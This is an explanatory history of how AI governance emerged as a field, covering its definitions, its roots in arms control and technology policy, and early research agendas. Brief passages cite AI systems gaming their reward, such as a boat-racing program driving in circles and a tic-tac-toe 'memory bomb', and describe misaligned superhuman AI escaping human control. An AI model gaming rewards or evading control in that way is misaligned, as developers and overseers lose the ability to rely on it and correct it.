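# The emergence of AI governance as a research field

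## What is AI governance, and when did it become a field?

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include a law on AI in hiring, a company's procedure for deciding whether to release a model, and a treaty on autonomous weapons. The term also covers the study of these things. One strand of that study concerns advanced AI and the extreme harms it might cause, up to human extinction. In 2016 only a few researchers, mostly at Oxford and Yale, worked on that strand. By the end of 2023 it had research centres, think tanks, teams inside AI companies and large funders.

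### Two definitions

The strand was first based at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study big questions about the future of civilisation. FHI closed in April 2024. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined it in 2017 to start a programme on the governance of AI. His research agenda for the programme, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), defined "the AI governance problem" as the problem of "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" that would best secure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. By advanced AI he meant systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018, whether or not they had anything like general intelligence.

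Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) defined AI governance more broadly. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was by then FHI's most important funder. It included all the local and global "norms, policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions" that shape how AI systems affect society, including institutions outside government. It said it would fund both research into what good governance would be and efforts to get companies and governments to adopt it.

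Dafoe's wording describes a task, so a law that made AI more dangerous would be a failure at that task. Open Philanthropy's definition covers whatever affects the outcome, so the same law would count as AI governance. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of lecture slides by Dafoe, gives both senses of the word. In the descriptive sense, governance is the processes by which people make decisions and carry them out. In the normative sense, it is a good set of such processes, usually meaning effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. Dafoe's definition is also narrower than Open Philanthropy's. It covers global arrangements for advanced AI, while Open Philanthropy's includes local arrangements and AI of any capability.

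Later writers drew on both. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an introduction for newcomers that was circulating by early 2022, used Open Philanthropy's sentence almost unchanged, with an acknowledgement, but added "bringing about" at the start, which defined the field as an activity rather than a subject matter. *Advanced AI Governance*, a long literature review, defined its field as the study and shaping of local and global governance systems for existing and future AI. It also gave the field the purpose of helping the world navigate the transition to advanced AI, which is close to Dafoe's.

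### Governance, safety and ethics in one example

Two neighbouring fields, AI safety and AI ethics, deal with much of the same technology as AI governance. AI safety is mainly technical research on making AI systems do what their developers intend and avoid serious harm. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms of AI in use, including problems of fairness, accountability, labour and privacy.

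Dafoe's own scenario shows where the boundaries are. He asked readers to suppose that within a year a leading AI lab sees profound progress ahead and concludes that a big push would probably give it superhuman abilities in strategically important areas in 6 to 24 months. He listed lie detection, cyber-operations, persuasion and AI research among these areas.

A safety researcher would ask whether the system will do what the lab wants, and how anyone could tell before switching it on. The worry is partly that a capable system may reach its goal in a way nobody had in mind. Dafoe collected small examples from earlier AI. A program in a boat-racing game accumulated reward by driving in circles, and a tic-tac-toe program learned to beat its rivals with a "memory bomb". The same behavior would be much more serious in a system that can break into computer networks.

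The governance questions are about the people involved. Who decides whether the lab makes its big push, and who can overrule them? Would the lab take an extra year for testing if it believed a competitor was six months behind? Should it tell its government, and what could that government lawfully do? If two states agreed to hold back, how would each check that the other was doing so? More generally, Dafoe distinguished safety, which concerns how developers build AI, from governance, which concerns the institutions and contexts in which they build it and others use it. Governance, in his account, tries to give developers and users the incentives, time, training and support to act for everyone's benefit.

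Someone working in AI ethics might ask whether the lie detector makes more mistakes with some accents or disabilities than with others, whose recordings the lab trained it on, and whether those people agreed. They might also ask whether an employer can use it in a job interview and who is responsible for a false accusation. These questions apply even if the system isn't superhuman, and people have asked them about much weaker software.

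Some of these questions belong to both ethics and governance. Who is responsible for a false accusation is an ethical question, and any law that settles it is governance. Dafoe noted that all the work needed to build beneficial AI can be divided into safety and governance, with no overlap, which leaves ethics without a category of its own. In his slides, he listed privacy, fairness and accountability together with safety and alignment (making an AI system's aims match human ones) under the heading "Politics of Algorithms". The fields fit together quite well in theory, but the people in them often got along less well.

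At the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), work on AI governance grew out of work on AI safety. Sandberg, a long-standing member, recalls in the institute's closing report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that staff had come to think a technical solution might not be enough, because getting developers to use it was a separate set of problems.

### Ideas behind the concern with extreme risk

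FHI's central topic was existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A global dictatorship that could never be overthrown might count, even if it killed nobody. Much of the interest in such risks came from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. If people's wellbeing matters equally whenever they live, and very many people may live after us, then a catastrophe that cuts off the future is far worse than its immediate death toll.

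Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per unit of money or effort. According to Sandberg, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill brought its ideas together in Oxford. A key early paper by Ord was about health programmes in poor countries, whose cost-effectiveness varied so widely that a donor who failed to choose among them could easily lose 99% of the good the money might have done. The movement adopted FHI's concern with existential risk, and FHI in turn began to choose its research topics by asking where its work would make the most difference.

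Dafoe wrote that he concentrated on extreme risks in the 2018 agenda partly because his intended readers, including many effective altruists, gave priority to extreme stakes. He added that this focus did not necessarily mean extreme dangers were highly likely.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder explained it in a blog post that also announced a new funding priority. There Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to classify AI by its consequences and leave aside whether a machine resembles a human mind. He described three kinds of system that would probably qualify:

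- AI able to do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution
- AI able to perform, at roughly the cost of a human worker, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology with AI at its core that itself becomes the main driver of such a change

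Karnofsky admitted that his definition of transformative AI left plenty of room for judgment. He deliberately made the term broader than two older ones: artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence, which greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. AI could be transformative without being either. Open Philanthropy later gave an extreme example in which the United States and Russia automated key parts of nuclear command with quite limited AI, causing an unintended large-scale nuclear war. Those limited systems would have had a large enough effect to meet the definition. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He said this estimate was important to ranking the cause as highly as Open Philanthropy planned to, but stressed that nobody had much evidence on the question.

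Dafoe used the same term with a lower threshold. He defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", something between the reorganisation of an industry and a new industrial revolution. He thought a narrow definition would cut researchers off from the wider discussion of AI's effects, most of which concerned smaller changes, while a loose one could distract them from the largest changes. Readers of the early literature therefore need to check how large a change an author means.

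### The wider literature

Most people use the phrase "AI governance" to mean something else. Lawyers use it for questions of liability, discrimination and data protection. Companies usually use it for compliance, which means keeping an inventory of AI systems, assessing their risks, documenting them and making someone responsible for them. Ethicists and public bodies use it for principles of responsible AI and ways of applying them. The history below covers the work on advanced AI and includes the wider literature where the two overlap.

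Open Philanthropy called AI governance a "large tent" and thought that relatively few people inside it shared its focus on transformative AI. It found this understandable because transformative AI was speculative, was further off than most organisations plan for and might be impossible to do anything about until later. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* estimated that perhaps 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for the very long term, though this was one author's guess. A reader objected that the post's examples included organisations where few staff had this motive, and the author agreed. The reader thought there were very few such staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

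So the size of the strand depends on whether one counts people by what they care about or by what they produce. Open Philanthropy based its grants on what people produced, and was willing to fund useful work by people with no interest in transformative AI. *Advanced AI Governance* went further, covering studies of present-day AI and even histories of other technologies if they helped answer part of the problem. Such broad coverage is sensible for a reader looking for ideas, but it makes the field look larger than the group of people who would have said they belonged to it.

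The strands also overlapped in practice. Organisations close to effective altruism sent comments on the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI whose drafters had begun with present-day uses in mind. At a 2020 conference on AI, ethics and society, FHI researchers presented their proposal for a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to share extraordinary profits with humanity.

### How to recognise a new field

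Philosophers and funders have set different tests for when a topic becomes a field. *Discoveries and The Emergence of New Fields in Science* (1978) defines a field of science as a central problem, relevant facts, expectations about what a solution should look like, and methods, concepts and theories for reaching one. The James Irvine Foundation's *The Strong Field Framework*, a guide for charities and their funders, uses social criteria instead, such as a shared identity, standards of practice and funding.

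In 2017, before most of the field existed, Open Philanthropy researcher Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. He chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. His main finding was that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres, often work. Bioethics had grown this way from the late 1960s, on what he estimated as $10–20 million of early funding. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had grown very slowly, partly, he thought, because their advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields.

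Six signs of a field are fairly easy to check for AI governance: a named problem, research agendas, paid jobs, funders, training routes, and places to publish and meet. The name, the agenda and the first dedicated programme all date from 2017 and 2018. Sandberg writes that with the events of 2017 "the field had a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". He was describing his own institute and warns that his account is not unbiased, but his dates match the documents. The documents also show how small the field was. In 2018, Dafoe still described scholarly attention to the AI revolution as "negligible".

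Large-scale funding and training came somewhat later. Open Philanthropy lists its grants with rough estimates of how much of each went to AI governance. By those estimates, it made one grant almost entirely for AI governance in 2016, three in 2017, three in 2018, one in 2019 (to CSET) and fourteen in 2020, though these counts don't reflect the size of the grants. FHI opened a two-year programme for young researchers in 2018, which covered governance among other subjects. By about 2022, newcomers could also apply for policy fellowships and take online courses.

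Venues were the weakest of the six. Researchers published in other fields' journals and conferences, on their institutes' websites and on internet forums, and they never published a good deal of their work. *Advanced AI Governance* estimated that it had captured at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, largely because the work was so scattered and often unpublished.

It is therefore fair to date the field's beginning to 2017–2018, though it depended on one small team until 2020. The 1978 test gives a less settled answer. Researchers shared a central problem, but they borrowed their methods from political science, economics, law, history and forecasting, and *Advanced AI Governance* still found that the field's different research programmes were unclear to insiders as well as outsiders.

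### Timeline, 2014–2023

- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of machines far more intelligent than people, and it becomes a bestseller. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, starts work.
- 2015: The Future of Life Institute brings AI researchers and FHI staff together at a conference in Puerto Rico and awards its first research grants.
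- May 2016: Karnofsky announces that Open Philanthropy plans to make risks from advanced AI a major priority.
- 2017: Dafoe starts the governance programme at FHI and completes the first draft of his agenda in July.
- 2018: FHI and its partners publish a report on malicious uses of AI in February. Dafoe releases the full agenda in August.
- 2019: CSET opens at Georgetown University.
- 2020: Open Philanthropy publishes its definition of AI governance and a list of its grants.
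- 2021: Dafoe's programme, by then the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), leaves Oxford and becomes independent.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- November 2023: The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

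## Which older fields did it draw on?

The closest predecessors of AI governance were arms control theory, political science on how experts influence governments, technology policy and the law of robots. Citations and researchers' careers document the influence of some of this work. For the rest, somebody noticed a resemblance after the field had formed, which is much weaker evidence of influence.

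### Arms control

Around 1960, American strategists began to ask which military arrangements the United States and the Soviet Union might both prefer while remaining enemies. This aim was more modest than disarmament or the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The best-known account is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. According to their definition of arms control, which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints, relations between potential enemies involve more than "pure conflict and opposition" because both sides want to avoid a war neither intends, keep down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the violence if war breaks out.

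*The Future of Arms Control*, a journal article from the same period, pointed out that arms control in this sense doesn't always mean fewer weapons. Suppose each side keeps its bombers on a few open airfields. Whoever attacks first could destroy the other's whole force, so in a crisis both have a reason to strike early. If both move their weapons to submarines, striking first gains them little, even if they have more weapons in total. The same reasoning made missile defences look dangerous. A country that could shoot down the missiles its enemy fired in retaliation might dare to attack, and the enemy would build more missiles to get through.

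Donald Brennan, who edited another 1961 book on the subject, proposed that arms control should reduce the dangers of existing policies by more than the risk the controls themselves add. The same test applies to AI, since an inspector who can examine a company's models might also leak them.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced how these ideas reached Moscow. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on the theories and models of a small group of American experts. Jerome Wiesner, one of the group, had directed the staff of a government study of nuclear defence and came away convinced that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union matched the American effort. Most senior officers thought the group's theories odd, but the American government used them as its basis for negotiation, and over time they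 spread to the Soviet side. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences, but in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited them.

Adler was arguing against structural realists, who explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power between them. Realists could reply that by 1972 the two sides had similar numbers of missiles and both wanted to avoid an expensive competition in defences. Those pressures help explain why the governments wanted a deal, but they explain less well why it restricted defensive weapons, which most people would have thought harmless. Adler also found that the experts belonged to several factions, which agreed on just enough to oppose their common rivals. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

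AI governance drew on the study of arms control. Dafoe wrote in his 2018 agenda that AI might transform power as much as the nuclear revolution had. The agenda's section on avoiding or ending a race covers verification and enforcement, and the agenda also cites legal research on how states comply with arms control agreements. The people Dafoe thanked included Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal, political scientists who study conflict and cooperation between states. The field took from this tradition the idea that rivals can have a common interest in caution, and that researchers can study how rivals check each other's promises.

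The evidence for Adler's own influence is weaker. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *The emergence of cooperation*, recommended the article and described its scientists and strategists as similar in many ways to the effective altruism community. The post mistakenly called Emanuel Adler "Alfred". A commenter replied that they had already used Adler's work to draw lessons for military AI. So people in the movement read Adler and liked the comparison, but that doesn't mean the field's founders set out to copy the experts he described.

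Nuclear arms control is a poor guide to AI in at least one important respect. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the conditions for success into desirability, which weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, and feasibility. AI does badly on feasibility. Satellites can count missile silos, but software is easy to copy and hide, and most of it has peaceful uses. The same paper compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, concluded that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, though limits on specific uses may be possible. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, observed that the nuclear comparison came back into fashion just as several nuclear treaties had collapsed,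 and that some people consider it a distraction from what is new about AI.

### How experts influence governments

Adler called his experts an epistemic community. The editor of the journal issue in which his study appeared, Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share:

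- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help
- standards for judging what counts as knowledge
- a common policy project

In Haas's account, such a community gains influence when governments face a problem they don't understand, such as damage to the ozone layer, and ask experts for advice. The experts explain its causes and likely consequences, which helps governments work out their own interests. If some of these experts take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the problem.

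Haas thought that how far states follow expert advice still depends heavily on the distribution of power between them. One study in the same issue, on the economists who planned the post-war economy, found that experts could agree only on matters outside the main political disputes. Advanced AI will probably become a subject of such disputes before long.

Early AI governance met about half of Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Many of its members worried about extreme risks and believed that competition would make developers careless, but they agreed much less on methods or policies. In 2020 Open Philanthropy still couldn't say whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for example by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards.

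### The Nunn–Lugar Act

Open Philanthropy opened its 2020 account of its grants with a favourite example of experts changing policy. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up. It had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 tonnes of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities, many of them in severe financial trouble. Dick Cheney, then the American defense secretary, pointed out that if the Soviets kept control of 99% of 25,000 weapons, they would still lose 250.

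The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the danger. Ash Carter, later a defense secretary, and several colleagues wrote its report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. Shortly before it came out, Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". The senators brought in others, and by Nunn's account they built a consensus within three or four weeks. Carter helped their staff draft the law.

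The resulting programme gave former Soviet states hundreds of millions of dollars and technical help to dismantle weapons and secure nuclear material. By 2013 it had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

A research grant, tiny compared with the cost of the programme, had preceded one of the most successful security policies of the period. This was a strong example for a funder like Open Philanthropy, which practised "hits-based giving", accepting many failures for the chance of a few enormous successes. Open Philanthropy admitted that it might never fund anything in AI governance with as much effect.

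Open Philanthropy said it meant the example only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, not to suggest that AI risk resembles the risk of "loose nukes" or that aggressive arms control for AI was urgent. The two cases differ greatly, since warheads are physical objects that inspectors can count, and the governments that held them accepted American help to get rid of them.

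According to Carter's own later account, Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar programme when he briefed them. The report may well have persuaded other senators and improved the law, but something like the programme might have happened without it.

### Technology policy

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. Society can easily steer a technology while it is young, but doesn't yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, few people in 1900 could have foreseen that cars would cause traffic jams and smog, and by the time everyone could see these problems, cities had grown up around the car.

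AI governance began from a worry very similar to Collingridge's. When Dafoe presented his research at CISAC, a Stanford centre for international security, the abstract, *Governing the AI Revolution*, warned that solutions were needed by an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". The field seems to have reached this worry largely on its own, since anyone who expects a powerful technology to arrive soon will want to start early. Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to reverse, so that society could correct its mistakes as it found them. That remedy also fits extreme risks badly, because nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone.

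The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to address the first half of the dilemma by studying the likely effects of new technologies, and closed it in 1995. Its reports usually laid out options and left the choice to Congress. Countries such as Denmark and the Netherlands copied the office and later developed ways of involving the public.

This tradition's documented influence on AI governance came mostly through Miles Brundage, who worked at FHI while finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University under David Guston, a leading scholar of how to anticipate the effects of technology. His dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, 2019), applied a European framework called responsible research and innovation, which had grown partly out of technology assessment. Under the framework, researchers should anticipate effects, include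 the people affected, reflect on their own assumptions and respond to what they learn. Brundage judged AI governance weak on all four and tried out some remedies, including a scenario-planning workshop in June 2017. He also found "little connection" between the new work on AI and existing scholarship on governing technology.

AI researchers mention the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, more than any other episode from biology. The year before, a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg had asked colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, came to Asilomar to decide what to do next. They agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments and to resume most of the work under precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose, such as sealed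 laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines.

AI researchers openly borrowed from Asilomar. A panel of them met there in 2009, and in 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference there and published the *Asilomar AI Principles*. Asilomar appealed to them because biologists had paused their own work before anyone was hurt. But NIH could withhold grants from biologists who ignored its guidelines, while the companies that build the largest AI models pay for their own research. A model is also harder to contain once its developer has published it. Brundage notes that a public website was running the largest version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 less than an hour after its release in November 2019.

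Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, whose criticism Brundage cites, objected that the scientists at the original Asilomar meeting had reduced a broad public question to laboratory safety and then answered it themselves.

### Robot law and early AI policy

Lawyers and computer scientists were discussing how to govern AI well before 2017. The journal *AI & Society* dates from 1987 and *Artificial Intelligence and Law* from 1992, though in Brundage's view neither remained central to the debate. From 2012, the annual We Robot conference gave American legal scholars a livelier venue. One of them, Ryan Calo, argued that robots would pose problems for the law because they can do physical harm, behave in ways their makers didn't foresee, and lead people to treat them as social beings. In 2014 he proposed a federal robotics commission to advise other agencies.

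In a 2016 law review article on regulating AI, Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Makers of certified systems would have more limited liability. Later proposals to license the most capable models also relied on checks before release, though licensing is stricter because selling without a licence is illegal.

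Scherer thought AI would be hard to regulate partly because people could develop it without large, visible facilities. This is much less true of the biggest models, which need data centres full of specialised chips.

Robot law gave AI governance practical tools such as certification and liability rules. Its scholars were mostly thinking about driverless cars, drones and household machines, and some were impatient with concern about superintelligence. Brundage lists Calo among the critics of that concern, some of whom thought it a distraction from more pressing problems.

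Computer scientists also organised their own reviews. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar. The response encouraged him to design a much longer study, according to Grosz and Stone's *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018). The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, started at Stanford in December 2014. A new panel would reassess AI and its effects on society about every five years for at least a century.

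The organisers had expected to spend several years preparing, but public interest grew so quickly that they rushed to publish the first report in September 2016. Its 17 authors looked at eight areas of life in a typical North American city in 2030, including transport, healthcare and work. They called for more money for research on the social effects of AI and more technical expertise in government, and warned that badly informed regulation could be a "tragic mistake". The report helped shape a series of White House workshops on AI.

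AI100 had the long time horizon that people worried about extreme risks wanted, but its first report covered almost none of their concerns. Its theme was city life, so it left out military uses. In 2018, Grosz and Stone, who had led the project's committee and its first panel, wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They reasoned that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms, but within a few years companies were selling general-purpose models to millions of people.

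## How did the first research agendas define the problem?

While the AI100 panel studied city life in 2030, researchers at FHI were already asking what governments should do if machines far more capable than people arrived this century. Between 2016 and 2018, they and their colleagues wrote three texts that shaped the new field: a research agenda by Dafoe, a paper on policy for superintelligence, and a report on criminal and hostile uses of AI. In the same years, Ryan Calo, the robot law scholar, and the AI Now Institute in New York wrote agendas that covered some of the same subjects but left out most of the extreme risks.

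### Why begin with the worst cases?

At an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, Dafoe explained his priorities by talking about war, which he had studied before AI. Most wars are fairly small, but the two world wars killed far more people than all the others on his charts. He argued that someone who wants to reduce the harm from war should therefore study the largest wars, including ones worse than any so far. He also put numbers on the longtermist case for preventing extinction: a billion people living sustainably on Earth for a billion years would make about 10,000 trillion lives, though he told the audience not to take the numbers too seriously. This calculation gives a reason to care about extreme risks, but it isn't evidence that a research group in Oxford could reduce them.

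Dafoe also needed evidence that very powerful AI might arrive fairly soon, so he used a 2016 survey he had helped run with Katja Grace and three others. They asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About 350 people answered, roughly a fifth of those contacted. According to Dafoe, the median respondent gave about a 10% chance of this happening within ten years and 25% within twenty. The median respondent also gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

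Dafoe warned in a footnote that these forecasts were not especially reliable. Nobody knew whether events that the respondents called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time, and knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting the progress of the whole field. The forecasts also depended heavily on how the question was worded. The survey's combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When respondents were asked about fully automating every occupation, the equivalent estimate was more than 120 years, although a machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job. The survey was decent evidence that many experts didn't rule out powerful AI within decades, but a poor guide to when it would arrive.

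### Dafoe's four catastrophes

The agenda named four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- robust totalitarianism, in which leaders use lie detection, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons to hold on to power
- war between great powers, because AI makes it tempting to strike first or speeds up a crisis until people can't manage it
- superhuman AI whose aims don't fully match human values, which could cause human extinction
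- a gradual erosion of values, in which everyone has to keep giving up what they care about in order to keep up with competitors

Only one of these requires AI to escape human control. Dafoe thought the others could come from fairly ordinary uses of AI in a badly organised world. For example, dictators have historically needed soldiers' cooperation to put down a revolt, and autonomous weapons could remove that check. He regarded all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and believed that good institutions could greatly reduce them.

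The erosion of values is the vaguest of the four. When Dafoe wrote about it again in 2020, a reader objected that companies often compete by offering more safety, and that where they don't, their customers may not want it. Only 2% of Ford's customers chose seat belts when the company offered them for $27. The reader thought competition causes too little safety mainly when the danger falls on outsiders. Dafoe agreed that danger to outsiders makes the problem much worse, but replied that people in a close contest may also accept more danger to themselves to win. Both points can be true, but the reader's is more useful for policy because it directs attention to cases where outsiders bear the danger.

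### The three parts of the agenda

Dafoe divided the field into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. He compared them to three tasks in planning a new city: learning the price and strength of steel, understanding what the developers, residents and businesses want, and drawing a plan they could all accept.

The technical part began with how suddenly AI might improve. Dafoe used a simple function to show why progress could jump. Suppose that progress depends on three inputs and is only as good as the scarcest one:

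f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

AI progress may depend on several inputs at once, so a shortage of one can hold it back even when the others are plentiful. For example, a large stock of computer chips might be of little use until somebody found a better algorithm, and then AI could improve very quickly. A government watching only the results would have little warning, so Dafoe wanted researchers to measure the inputs, which he listed as computing power, talent, data, insight and money.

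This part of the agenda also asked how much safety would cost compared with building the system. If it would cost 1–10% as much, modest effort would be enough. At 10–100%, the outcome depends largely on incentives. Companies might pay willingly, as they do to keep bridges from collapsing, or only after a few accidents had led to lawsuits and new rules. The second possibility assumes that recoverable accidents will happen before an unrecoverable one. If the cost is above 100%, the task is like a moon landing without a single test launch, in Dafoe's comparison. He didn't choose between these views, though how much governance the world needs depends heavily on which is right.

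The politics part covered relations within countries, the world economy and international security. Dafoe expected AI to increase inequality and to favour a few very large firms, which might lead other countries to support "national champions". He thought security was potentially the most important area. States might take control of AI research or stop its publication, and a race between them might leave too little time for testing. This worry was central to his Boston talk, where he discussed the idea that aligning AI with human values might be quite easy with enough time to test the finished system, and almost impossible otherwise.

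Dafoe was fairly pessimistic about the chances of an international agreement. He thought states would find it hard to agree on what counts as compliance and to check it quickly, and that they might gain a lot by cheating. But they might come to see the danger of a race and the benefits of cooperation as unusually large. He called for research on technical ways to make verification easier.

In the last part, on ideal governance, Dafoe asked what people would build if they could cooperate well. He saw a tension between security, which might require close surveillance of AI projects, and autonomy, which includes the freedom of people and states to run their own affairs. He hoped to establish good arrangements early, while the stakes were low and nobody knew who would end up rich. By his own account, ideal governance was the least developed part of the agenda and of the field.

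### Policy for a world with superintelligence

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, three researchers at FHI, had begun work on this subject in 2016 with a paper first called *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. In the final version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), they assumed that superintelligence might arrive this century and asked what good policy would look like in that case. Since people disagree about what is good, they tried to say how each person's existing views should change.

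They called this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and the arrows show which way each one should move. For example, someone who gives economic equality an importance of X today should give it a new importance, f_Y(X), under the special conditions Y that superintelligence would bring. The method is useful only if the arrows follow some pattern, because otherwise f would just be a list of separate answers for each ideology.

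The paper's best example is generosity. Bostrom and colleagues imagined giving everyone on Earth $40,000 a year using 5% of world output. The world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, which is about six doublings. At that size, even somebody who cared only slightly about the poor would have good reason to support the payment, because it would cost so little. The most important condition is that whoever controls the wealth isn't completely indifferent to other people.

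The paper derived twelve aims in this way and grouped them under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Some concerned digital minds that might deserve moral consideration. If such a mind could vote and copy itself, it could multiply its votes. A democracy would have to deny some persons the vote, restrict copying, or accept that those who could afford more copies would have more power.

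Bostrom and colleagues' claim to be neutral between ideologies is harder to defend for the aim they called "conditional stabilization". Under this aim, if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination, somebody should be able to prevent it, perhaps through intensive global surveillance or a single authority at the top of the world order. Someone who fears tyranny most might want the opposite in those conditions, with power spread more widely. Bostrom and colleagues left concrete proposals to later research, so the paper was more useful for judging a plan than for making one.

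### The report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had a much shorter time horizon, covering only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors included researchers from FHI, Cambridge, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. One of them was Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic.

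The report's basic argument was about the cost of an attack. A fraudster could send a crude email to a million people, or spend hours studying one person and write something convincing. With AI, the fraudster could send a million convincing emails. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible and make attacks harder to trace. They applied this to three areas:

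- digital security, such as automated hacking and imitation of a person's voice
- physical security, such as attacks by swarms of small drones
- political security, such as surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked videos

They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that AI researchers consider misuse when choosing their projects, that the field borrow methods from computer security, and that more kinds of people join the discussion. These recommendations were easy to agree with, but the questions they proposed for future research went further. They asked whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, and whether companies could let customers use a powerful system without handing over its technical details. They also warned that a company could use fear of misuse as an excuse to protect commercial secrets.

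Brundage and colleagues excluded mass unemployment and races between developers, though they called these problems "real, important, and urgent". They mentioned superhuman AI only briefly, citing the same 2016 survey that Dafoe and the superintelligence paper cited. They therefore covered little of Dafoe's agenda beyond surveillance by authoritarian states and some near-term military dangers. But the narrow scope let security officials recognise the threats as versions of ones they already handled, and let readers check within a few years whether the predictions were right. AI-assisted hacking and fraud with cloned voices have since become familiar problems.

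### Two agendas from outside

Calo wrote *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) as a guide for policymakers, investors and students. Boing Boing (2017), a technology and culture website, summarised its five topics as justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy, and taxation and the displacement of labour. Calo preferred the word "policy" to "ethics" partly because a company can break an ethical principle without penalty. He criticised the concern about superintelligence and did not expect AI to destroy humanity in the foreseeable future.

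AI Now, led by Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, published its first annual report in 2016 and became an institute at New York University the next year. Its reports focused on the people AI systems were used on, such as defendants, welfare claimants and workers. The 2017 report called on public agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders can't examine. The 2018 report called for strict regulation of facial recognition and for stronger regulators in each sector.

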